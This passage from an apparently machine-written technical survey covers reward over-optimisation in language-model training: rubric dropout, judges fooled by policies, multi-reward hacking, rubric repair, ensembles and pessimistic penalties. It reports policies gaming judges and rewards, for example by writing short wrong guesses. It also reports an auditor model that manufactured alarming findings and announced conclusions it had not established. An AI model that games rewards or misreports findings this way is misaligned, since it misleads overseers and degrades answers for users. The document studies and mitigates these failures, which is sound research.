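| 8B, science | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medical | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medical | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, 50% dropout recovered about two-thirds of the gold score's fall from its peak in medicine and two-fifths in science, where the score still fell 16 points. Dropout hardly changed the peaks, so a developer who could stop at the peak would gain little from it.

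Nearly all of these figures come from single training runs. The exception is the 4-billion-parameter model in the medical setting, which the researchers trained twice with 50% dropout. One run averaged 26.2%, but the other averaged 23.1%, no better than training without dropout. Gains of two or three points could therefore be due to chance. The largest model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are harder to attribute to chance.

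Rubrics often repeat the same requirement, which weakens dropout. If two criteria are duplicates, dropping each 50% of the time removes both only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together. It beat ordinary dropout in all six reported comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point margin came from a comparison with the weaker of two ordinary dropout runs, and the stronger one outscored both Block Dropout runs.

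### The judge's ability or its lead over the policy

Weak judges are easier to exploit. They make more mistakes and are less capable relative to the policy they grade, and either difference could explain this.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics, using rewards from a frozen, weaker judge. The reward kept rising, but the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With an even weaker judge, the model began exploiting the judge sooner. Adding a critic trained to argue against each solution kept the judge reliable for longer and raised the peak to 74.7%. This worked only with a word limit on the critic, which otherwise wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate.

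Weakening the judge changes both its ability and how much more capable it is than the policy, so an experiment that varies only the judge can't separate the two effects. Wang (2026) varied both the policy and the judge in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*. Wang trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics problems, in 12 pairings with judges of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The judges saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer.

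Wang measured exploitation by the "fooled fraction", which is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, divided by the largest possible increase. If a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers at the start and 60% later, the fooled fraction would be 0.5. The table shows two comparisons that Wang chose in advance, each between two policy–judge pairings. AUC is the chance that the judge, before training, scored a random correct answer above a random wrong one.

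| Policy | Judge | Judge's size relative to policy | AUC | Step at which fooled fraction reached 0.5 | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 3B | 6.3 | 0.84 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | 7B | 4.9 | 0.87 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | 1.5B | 3.1 | 0.74 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | 3B | 2.0 | 0.81 | 37 | 0.65 |

In these comparisons, a larger lead over the policy did not make a judge last longer. The policy fooled the 3-billion-parameter judge in the first row 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge in the second, although the smaller judge's lead was at least as large. In the second comparison, the judge with the larger lead also failed first, about twice as fast. Measuring the lead by ability instead of size gives the same ordering.

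Over all 12 pairings, judges with a higher AUC ended up less fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 and a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. The timing of exploitation had a correlation of 0.51 with AUC and 0.15 with the judge's lead, but both intervals include zero, so the experiment can't formally distinguish the two explanations. It also provides little evidence about the situation that concerns Kenton and colleagues, because only one judge was smaller than its policy, and that judge solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

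Within each model family, the larger judge was fooled less often, but size is a poor predictor of how often judges from different families are fooled. Among the judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the fooled fraction was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo 2.

### Comparison with the reward-model curves

The rise and fall in *Rubric Dropout* has the same shape as the curves Gao and colleagues found for trained reward models. The same pattern appears in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics results and in Mahmoud and colleagues' results with a weak judge. Scores in the weak-judge run peaked at step 200 on a separate medical benchmark and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450. They were still rising when training with the strong judge ended, so they might have peaked later.

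Better judges also delay or reduce the damage, as larger reward models did. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical experiment with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrongly credited criteria grew by about 25 percentage points each time, much as it had with 7 billion. Gao and colleagues also found little difference between their two sizes of policy.

In Wang's results, unlike the older pattern, accuracy never clearly rose before it fell. No pairing gained more than 4 percentage points on new problems. With the 1.5-billion-parameter judge, the smaller policy's accuracy dropped from 33% to 9% while the judge came to accept nearly all its answers. Training the larger policy on the true answers raised its accuracy by 5.4 points, so the lack of a clear rise for that policy was due to the judge's reward. Training the smaller policy on the true answers produced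 no detectable gain, so it remains unclear whether a longer run would have shown an initial rise.

These experiments plot quality against training steps rather than KL divergence, so none of them tests Gao and colleagues' formulas. The older gold-model experiments had no equivalent to the harm caused by gaps in a rubric, because the gold model itself defined quality.

### Anthropic's reward for auditors

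Changing what the judge compares can make exploitation harder. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) describe an Anthropic project that trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two pointwise rewards, which score one investigation at a time. One measured how concerning the findings were, and the other was a pass-or-fail reward on models with a behaviour planted in their instructions. The auditor exploited both, by manufacturing alarming findings or by announcing conclusions it had not established.

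They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario. This pairwise reward was more robust, but keeping false alarms low also required benign models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise an auditor that always reported a problem would never be wrong.

In the best version, half of each training batch taught the auditor not to raise false alarms. It scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6, and it scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, slightly above Opus 4.6's 13.1, although the reward did not target realism separately. The auditor also got better at auditing harder models whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning.

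A policy can still exploit pairwise rewards because comparing two investigations cancels only the errors that inflate both scores equally, not a judge's preference for one style over another.

### When adding rewards favours the easier one

A sum of rewards can favour the wrong behaviour even if each reward is accurate. Suppose a developer gives 1 point for a correct answer and 1 point for a short one. A policy can write long, careful solutions that are correct 60% of the time, or short guesses that are always wrong. Each guess earns 1 point, while the solutions earn 0.6 on average.

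Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that, under a simplified version of GRPO, training converges on the easier behaviour if the secondary reward is certain and the main one is not. This happens even when some answers could earn both rewards and the policy initially favours the harder behaviour.

Reducing the weight of a secondary reward, such as a bonus for short answers, may not help, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of scores within each group. If a policy solves a problem 10% of the time, 43% of groups of eight answers contain no correct one, so only the bonus separates their scores. If four answers in such a group are short, they get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1, whether the bonus is 0.5 points or 0.001.

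In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems and counted how many it solved in at least one of four attempts:

| Reward | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness plus brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

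The last row is their remedy, in which a wrong answer earns 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1, so a wrong guess gains nothing by being short. To choose the main reward, they train briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. In every setting they tried, that reward was correctness.

Those experiments used checkable answers or program tests as the main reward. If a language-model judge supplied the main reward, a policy that fooled the judge would also receive the bonus.

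A rubric score is a weighted sum, so a policy can raise it by meeting easy criteria at the expense of hard ones. Mahmoud and colleagues found that completeness rose while correctness fell, which is consistent with this. Li and colleagues also tried Rubric Dropout on a combination of three rewards, for correctness, brevity and negative answers. The policy still exploited the two easy rewards, brevity and negative answers, as one would expect if dropout leaves the average incentive unchanged.

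### Repairing rubrics before training

Some gaps in a rubric can be found before any policy trains on it. RubricArmor, the method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Rubric Armor*, uses language models to attack and repair each rubric:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task.
2. The grader checks that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge, who doesn't see the rubric, confirms that it is seriously flawed.
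3. A repairer revises the rubric.
4. The revision stands only if the flawed answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other valid criteria intact.

The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France required only that the answer name Paris. An answer that placed Paris in Asia got full marks, so the revised rubric also covered the location.

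On nine sets of answer pairs, the better answer scored higher 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics, compared with 70.1% with rubrics written in a single attempt and 74.0% with the best rival method. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker described possible flaws without writing an answer that contained them, so most of the gain depended on having a concrete flawed answer. The repaired rubrics were barely longer than the originals.

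Yang and colleagues then trained three policies on 2,000 user questions with each kind of rubric. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and measure. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark from 15.6% to 24.3%, while the best rival reached 22.8%. Because the win rate is adjusted for answer length, padding is an unlikely explanation for the gain. The evidence about over-optimisation is indirect, however, because the researchers did not track proxy and gold scores through training. The method also depends on the judge that confirms each flaw, and the judge's mistakes can end up in the repaired rubric.

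## Penalising uncertain scores

A pessimistic rule ranks answers by their scores minus a multiple of the uncertainty. In an earlier example, one familiar answer had an exact score and 20 worse, unfamiliar answers had noisy scores. An unfamiliar answer had the highest score 97% of the time. Subtracting one standard deviation of uncertainty from each score reduces that to 37%, and subtracting two reduces it to 3%.

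The deduction works because the uncertainty is larger for answers with unreliable scores. If the developer's measure gave all 21 answers the same uncertainty, the deduction would leave the ranking and its mistakes unchanged. A useful measure has to assign high uncertainty to the overrated answers that would otherwise win, which are often unlike anything in the reward model's training data. The methods below differ mainly in how they try to obtain such a measure.

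### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same answers, and their disagreement gives an estimate of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ into one reward. These were the mean $\bar R$, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance:

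$$\bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i - \bar R)^2$$

The table applies them to three invented answers, with $\lambda = 0.5$.

| Answer | Scores from five models | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

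Of the three rules, only the mean ranks the answer that one model overrated above the good answer. All three rank the answer that every model overrated above the good answer.

Taking the minimum also requires the models to share a zero point, which training on comparisons alone doesn't provide. If one model scored every answer to a prompt 5 points lower than the others, the minimum would always be that model's score. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

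Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and five proxies in each ensemble. They trained the five proxies on the same comparisons and varied only the random seed, which set the initial weights of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In some runs, they mislabelled 25% of the comparisons to imitate human disagreement.

With 44-million-parameter proxies and up to 12,500 candidates, the ensembles' final gold scores were about 30% higher than the average single proxy's when the labels were clean, and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The minimum and the variance penalty showed no over-optimisation, but the mean showed some with noisy labels.

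In reinforcement learning, the two pessimistic rules alone reduced over-optimisation, and adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the gold score from declining, and this stronger penalty considerably reduced the final score. The ensembles also helped with larger proxies and with different amounts of data, so a developer could combine an ensemble with a larger proxy or more data.

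### Mistakes that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles on human-labelled data and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model for each task. This let them compare ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members came from the same run.

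The 25 largest reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of Reddit summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Yet two models from different pretraining runs picked different winners from 16 candidates more than half the time. Models from the same pretraining run were more likely to make the same errors.

The ensembles worked better when their members were more diverse. Summaries selected using the average single model beat the unoptimised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% for an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% for an ensemble from five. Both ensembles averaged their members' scores, which was usually the best or nearly the best of the rules tested, so the choice of members mattered more here than the choice of rule.

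Even the most diverse ensembles missed some errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were lists, compared with roughly 8% of those in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original posts. When rewarded for factual consistency, the policy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. In each case, all the ensemble's members rewarded the change, so the error could not be detected from disagreement between them.

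A penalty based on disagreement between reward models misses any error the models share. Suppose each model's error has a variance of 1, and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging five models reduces the variance only to 0.84, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.8. The variance of the scores around their average is only about 0.2, so the penalty misses about four-fifths of the uncertainty.

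*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of unbiased reward models grows, the policy that optimises their average converges on the one that the true reward would produce. If the models share a bias, it converges instead on the policy that the biased average would produce.

Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier research showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad examples, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation can move a policy into a region where every model in the ensemble extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

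### Cheaper ensembles and distance from the data

Several full reward models take up a lot of memory during training. To reduce this, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, put three small scoring layers on one shared network and used the lowest of the three scores. Gold scores were similar to those obtained with three separate models. However, sharing a network doesn't solve the problem of shared errors and could make it worse, because all three scores depend on the same internal features.

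Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used a single reward model and measured how well its training data cover each answer. They represent an answer by the vector $e$ of numbers in the network's last layer, from which the model calculates the score. The uncertainty is

$$U = b\sqrt{e^{\top} M^{-1} e}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^{\top}$$

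where the sum runs over the answers in the comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $b$ and $\lambda$ are constants. With $b = \lambda = 1$, if 99 training answers lie along one direction with length 1, a new answer in that direction has an uncertainty of 0.1. An answer in a direction that never appeared in training has an uncertainty of 1.

This measure can rise even where the members of an ensemble would agree, but it depends on the last layer representing answers well. If the network doesn't distinguish a sound argument from an unsound one, the two will have similar vectors and therefore similar uncertainties.

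Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalising each answer separately is too pessimistic. Suppose it is unclear whether readers prefer formal or casual answers, so the correct scores could be +1 for formal answers and −1 for casual ones, or the reverse. Taking the worst case for each answer gives both a score of −1, but a policy that mixes them equally would average 0 in either case. Their method therefore uses the single set of scoring weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. It also subtracts the score of a reference answer, so the policy can still gain by moving towards answers known to be acceptable.

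### One formula for the aggregation rules

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty were originally separate heuristics. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives all three from a distributional reward model, which gives a probability distribution over an answer's possible rewards instead of a single score. The distribution could come from an ensemble or from a statistical model of uncertainty in the scoring layer.

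They imagine an adversary who can replace the believed distribution $p$ with a less favourable one, but pays $\beta$ for each nat of KL divergence between them. The worst average reward, including the adversary's payment, is

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln \mathbb{E}_{p}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big]$$

This is the pessimistic counterpart of the risk-seeking formula given earlier. $\tilde r$ approaches the mean when $\beta$ is very large, because the adversary can change almost nothing, and falls to the lowest possible reward as $\beta$ approaches zero and the penalty on changes disappears. For a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, $\tilde r$ is exactly the mean minus $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is the variance penalty with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$.

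The scores from a real ensemble may not be close to normally distributed. For example, if eight of ten models score an answer at 2 and the other two score it at −2, the mean is 1.2 and the variance is 2.56.

| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance$/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 1 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.25 | −1.60 | −3.92 |

At $\beta = 0.25$, the variance penalty gives a value far below the lowest score that any model assigned.

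Hahami and colleagues suggest using the same $\beta$ as the training run's KL penalty, which leaves no extra coefficient to tune. Coste and colleagues' results suggest caution, because their best coefficient for best-of-$n$ was $\lambda = 0.5$, which corresponds to $\beta = 1$, while the KL coefficient of 0.01 that worked in reinforcement learning would imply $\lambda = 50$. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that the two coefficients have different roles and need not match, and that a tuned $\lambda$ may compensate for badly calibrated uncertainty. Small ensembles also estimate the variance poorly. With five models and normally distributed scores, the typical error in the estimate is about 71% of the variance.

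### Coverage and the limits of best-of-n

A developer can also be pessimistic without estimating uncertainty for each answer, by limiting how much selection may favour rare ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse this approach using two quantities. The reward model's mean squared error over the starting policy's answers is $\varepsilon^2$. The coverage coefficient measures how rare a better policy's answers are under the starting policy $\pi_0$:

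$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the better policy $\pi^*$ always gives an answer that the starting policy produces 1% of the time, $C$ is 100. A high $C$ means poor coverage. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection method, there is some problem on which it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least $\tfrac14\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, however much computing power it uses.

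For rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall of best-of-$n$ is at most a constant times

$$\frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

once $n$ is large enough relative to the coverage coefficient. The term with $C$ falls as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as those of $\pi^*$. The other term is the cost of over-optimisation. Suppose one answer in $n$ is overrated by an amount $\Delta$ and the rest have correct scores. The mean squared error is then $\Delta^2/n$, so $\Delta$ can be as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$. At least one such answer appears among $n$ candidates about 63% of the time. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, errors this rare can be as large as 0.1 at $n = 100$ and 1 at $n = 10{,}000$.

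Choosing $n$ to balance the two terms gives a shortfall proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, which is worse than the best achievable rate of $\varepsilon$. Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $n$ can avoid this in general. Best-of-$n$ reaches the rate of $\varepsilon$ when none of the good policy's answers is extremely rare under the starting policy.

Their alternative replaces the usual KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals $\tfrac12(C-1)$ when $C$ is calculated for the trained policy. The ideal policy under this penalty is

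$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right\}$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward model's score and the cutoff $c$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers below the cutoff never appear. Above it, an answer's weight grows in proportion to its lead over the cutoff, whereas under a KL penalty the weight grows exponentially.

Suppose 90% of the starting policy's answers are useless and score 0, 9% are good and score 1, and 1% are exploits that score 2. Under a KL penalty, the share of good answers never exceeds about 32%, whatever the coefficient. Best-of-$n$ reaches 71% at $n = 25$. A chi-squared penalty reaches 82% at $\beta = 0.11$, but it can also be too weak, and at $\beta = 0.01$ the policy produces only exploits.

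The algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, approximates this policy without training. It estimates the cutoff from $n$ sampled answers, then draws fresh answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. With enough samples, its shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C} + \beta C + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}$$

The bound doesn't depend on $n$, so drawing more samples cannot push performance below the guaranteed level, though performance can still fall towards that level from above. Setting $\beta = \varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ gives the best achievable rate, but a developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$ and has to tune $\beta$. In tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, best-of-$n$'s accuracy rose and then fell as $n$ increased, while the new algorithm's accuracy levelled off.

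These are worst-case results, and Huang and colleagues note that mean squared error may be an unnecessarily conservative measure of a reward model's faults. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) re-examines whether best-of-$n$ is suboptimal under different assumptions.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

*From Curiosity to Caution* returns to penalising individual answers. Its method, called caution, uses a small predictor network that learns to reproduce the reward model's internal activity at one layer. The predictor trains on typical answers from the policy and needs no quality labels. It should predict the activity well for similar answers and badly for unfamiliar ones, so its squared error serves as the penalty:

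$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\|P(x,y) - T(x,y)\|^2$$

Here $T$ is the reward model's activity and $P$ is the prediction. The method penalises the same kind of error that the curiosity bonus in reinforcement learning rewards. In a simplified linear model, the paper proves that the penalty improves on ordinary best-of-$n$ under suitable conditions.

The researchers trained the predictor on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K training questions. They then selected from up to 512 answers to test questions from GSM8K and two sources the predictor had not seen. The unseen sources were MATH-500, which has harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, which covers a range of difficult reasoning tasks. The table gives the peak accuracy over all sample sizes, followed by the accuracy at $n = 512$.

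| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward minus penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty only | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline and raised the peak by 3.3 points. A developer who could choose the best number of candidates for ordinary best-of-$n$ would therefore still benefit from the penalty, but much less than the difference at 512 candidates suggests.

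The results on the other two tests are harder to interpret as pessimism, because a rule that uses only the penalty has no estimate of quality to lower. It picks the answer most familiar to the predictor. On BIG-Bench Hard, familiarity predicted correctness much better than the reward model did, and adding the reward halved the final accuracy. The combined rule failed because the penalty was too small to stop many overrated answers from being chosen.

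The researchers explain that the reward model scored answers to difficult problems by superficial signs of quality, such as detailed steps. Some of the penalty's success may also come from selecting answers in the expected format. In one of their examples, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 answers was long, wrong and lacked the required final line, while the cautious rule's choice for another question was short, correct and properly formatted. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks are also multiple choice, so an accuracy of 1.7% is lower than guessing would usually produce.

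The best balance between reward and penalty depends on how reliable the reward model is. On GSM8K, the researchers tried mixing weights from 0 (reward alone) to 1 (penalty alone). Final accuracy was highest at 0.8, but the penalty alone worked best on the two harder tests. Without correct answers for comparison, a developer would not know whether a mix or the penalty alone would work better.

Final accuracy on GSM8K also depended on what the predictor learned to reproduce. It never exceeded 74.9% when the target was a randomly initialised network instead of the reward model. Larger predictors roughly halved the prediction error but gave lower final accuracies, 78.4% to 80.2% compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the smaller ones. The researchers suggest that the larger predictors were also too good at predicting unfamiliar answers.

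### Teaching the reward model to be pessimistic

Pessimistic reward fine-tuning (PET) changes the reward model itself, so that its scores need no later deduction. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and repeat three steps:

1. Draw several answers to a prompt and find the one with the highest score.
2. Adjust the reward model to lower that answer's score relative to a reference policy's answer.
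3. In the same update, keep the model's predictions close to the human comparisons.

Lowering a high score that the comparisons strongly support makes the predictions worse and so increases the loss, but a high score that rests only on extrapolation can fall with little increase in the loss. PET thus searches directly for answers that would win selection, whereas an ensemble can penalise an answer only if its members happen to disagree about it.

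Xu and colleagues tested the method on Reddit summaries with 1-billion-parameter models, using a larger language model to compare the results with human-written summaries.

| Reward model and training | Win rate | Divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary, no KL penalty | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| PET, with KL penalty | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
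| PET, no KL penalty | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

PET made training without a KL penalty safe in this experiment, but its win rate was only 0.6 points higher than that of the ordinary method with a penalty. It helped best-of-64 more, raising the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. On a task of writing positive film reviews, where the true reward was known, PET with reinforcement learning scored 98.3 and the best alternative scored 95.0.

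Xu and colleagues also prove that best-of-$n$ with the PET reward performs nearly as well as best-of-$n$ with any other reward in the same class, provided that the data cover the answers that the other reward selects. The proof assumes that the reward model can represent the true reward exactly. The result therefore doesn't protect against a preference that the annotators share but the developer doesn't want, because PET is designed to preserve whatever preferences the comparisons support.

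### Pessimism in direct preference optimisation

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) applies pessimism to the policies, since DPO has no separate reward model to penalise. Its algorithm, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate subsets and trains a policy on each with a slightly more conservative version of the DPO loss. It then gives every answer a probability roughly proportional to the lowest that any of the policies assigns it. If three policies give an answer probabilities of 30%, 25% and 1%, PEPO uses the 1%, then rescales the probabilities of all answers to sum to 1.

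Agreement between policies trained on different subsets of the comparisons is better evidence than agreement between models that differ only in their seeds, because a random labelling error affects only one subset. A bias shared by all the annotators still affects every subset.

PEPO's theoretical advantage is that its guarantee requires good data coverage only of the policy used for comparison. A guarantee for ordinary DPO requires coverage of every policy it might produce, because its loss leaves the probabilities of answers outside the data undetermined. Ordinary DPO can therefore do badly even when the data cover a good policy well. Earlier pessimistic versions of DPO had similar guarantees but required knowing, at least approximately, which policy generated the answers in the dataset. Developers often lack that information when the answers come from other companies' models.

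In the experiments, ordinary DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then fell, while PEPO's levelled off when it used enough subsets. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO reached a best win rate of 76.1%, compared with 70.7% for a method with a chi-squared penalty. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%.

The proof only loosely supports these results. It applies to a finite table of prompts and answers, and the number of subsets it requires grows with the logarithm of the table's size. Even with 1,000 prompts and 100 possible answers, a 95% guarantee would need 67 subsets, but the experiments worked best with two or three because further division left each policy with too little data. PEPO also produces a rule for combining several policies rather than a single trained model, so Barla and colleagues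 recommend it only as the last stage of training.

### Good answers that look unusual

A penalty for uncertainty also lowers the scores of good unfamiliar answers. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 0.5 and is scored exactly, while an unfamiliar one is worth 1.5 and its score has a standard error of 1. Selecting the higher score picks the better answer 84% of the time, but only 16% of the time after a deduction of two standard errors. The same deduction prevented nearly all the mistakes in the example with 20 bad unfamiliar answers, so the right penalty depends on how good the unfamiliar answers tend to be and how many are competing.

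Proponents of pessimism make this objection to each other's methods. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticises the chi-squared approach for restricting all unusual answers equally, however likely the reward model is to be wrong about them. The paper's own method, caution, has a milder form of the same weakness, because a high prediction error shows that an answer is unfamiliar but not that its score is too high.

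Xu and colleagues' results are the clearest evidence that a distance limit can exclude a good policy. Their best summarisation policy was 114 nats from the reference, and adding a KL penalty reduced its win rate. But a policy trained on the ordinary reward model moved somewhat further from the reference and won only 7.2% of comparisons, so a developer could not have safely relaxed the limit without improving the reward.

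The results on MATH-500 count against a strong version of the objection. Correct answers to these problems were uncommon, yet choosing the most familiar answer still beat choosing the one with the highest reward. But accuracy fell from 13.6% to 11.9% as the number of candidates grew, which suggests that the most familiar answers were not the most likely to be correct. Pessimism would probably do more harm on a task where the best solution is original, such as an open research problem.

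The loss of good answers can also accumulate when the selected answers become training data. Each round makes unusual answers rarer, including good ones, and a predictor retrained on the new policy's answers would have even fewer examples like them. A developer with some trusted labels can estimate this loss by checking answers that have both a high score and a large penalty. If many of them are good, the penalty is discarding answers that the policy should learn from.

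## Optimistic selection when new feedback is collected

Choosing the items with the highest estimates is much safer when each chosen item then gets a new, trustworthy label. An overrated item tends to rank near the top, so the rule soon selects it and the new label lowers its estimate. Under a fixed scorer, the same item would keep ranking near the top and its advantage would compound. Underrated items are harder to correct, because a rule that picks only the highest estimates may never select them for labelling. An optimistic bonus for uncertainty helps with this.

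### The upper confidence bound

Researchers study this problem as a multi-armed bandit, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines with unknown payoffs. In the basic version in the textbook *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019), an algorithm picks one option in each of $T$ rounds and sees only that option's reward, a number between 0 and 1. If an option has $n$ labels with an average of $\bar\mu$, its upper confidence bound is

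$$\bar\mu + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln T}{n}}$$

The square root is the confidence radius. With probability at least $1 - 2/T^2$, every option's true value is within this radius of its estimate in every round.

Optimistic selection picks the option with the highest upper bound on its reward. The bound can be high because the estimate is high, in which case the option will probably give a high reward, or because the option has few labels, in which case trying it is informative. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) credits the best-known version, UCB1, to Auer and colleagues, who built on earlier work by Lai and Robbins.

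Suppose a developer is choosing between two styles of answer. Style A has a true value of 0.65, and its 25 labels average 0.65. Style B has a true value of only 0.40, but its four labels happen to average 0.70. For simplicity, the bonus is $0.5/\sqrt n$ and each new label equals the style's true value.

| Round | A's upper bound | B's estimate | B's upper bound | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.95 | B |
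| 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.86 | B |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.80 | B |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.76 | B |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.73 | A |

The rule then chooses A for 18 rounds. A's bonus shrinks as its labels accumulate, so the rule tries B again in round 23. Without new labels, B's upper bound would stay at 0.95, so the rule would choose B in every round and lose 0.25 each time.

The bonus slowed the correction in this example. A rule without it would have switched to A after one label, when B's estimate fell to 0.64. The bonus helps when early labels are too low by chance. If B were worth 0.80 but its first four labels averaged 0.55, a rule without a bonus would choose A forever. With the bonus, B's upper bound is 0.80, so the rule tries B, and after three more labels B's estimate is higher than A's.

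The labels also limit how often the rule can choose badly. If every true value lies within the radius around its estimate, the chosen option can be worse than the best one by at most twice the chosen option's radius, since otherwise the best option would have the higher upper bound. That radius shrinks each time the rule picks the option and receives a label. An option that is worse by 0.5 can therefore be chosen in at most about 220 of 1,000 rounds, or about 440 of a million. Without new labels, the radius never shrinks, so this limit does not apply.

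### Exploration bonuses for language models

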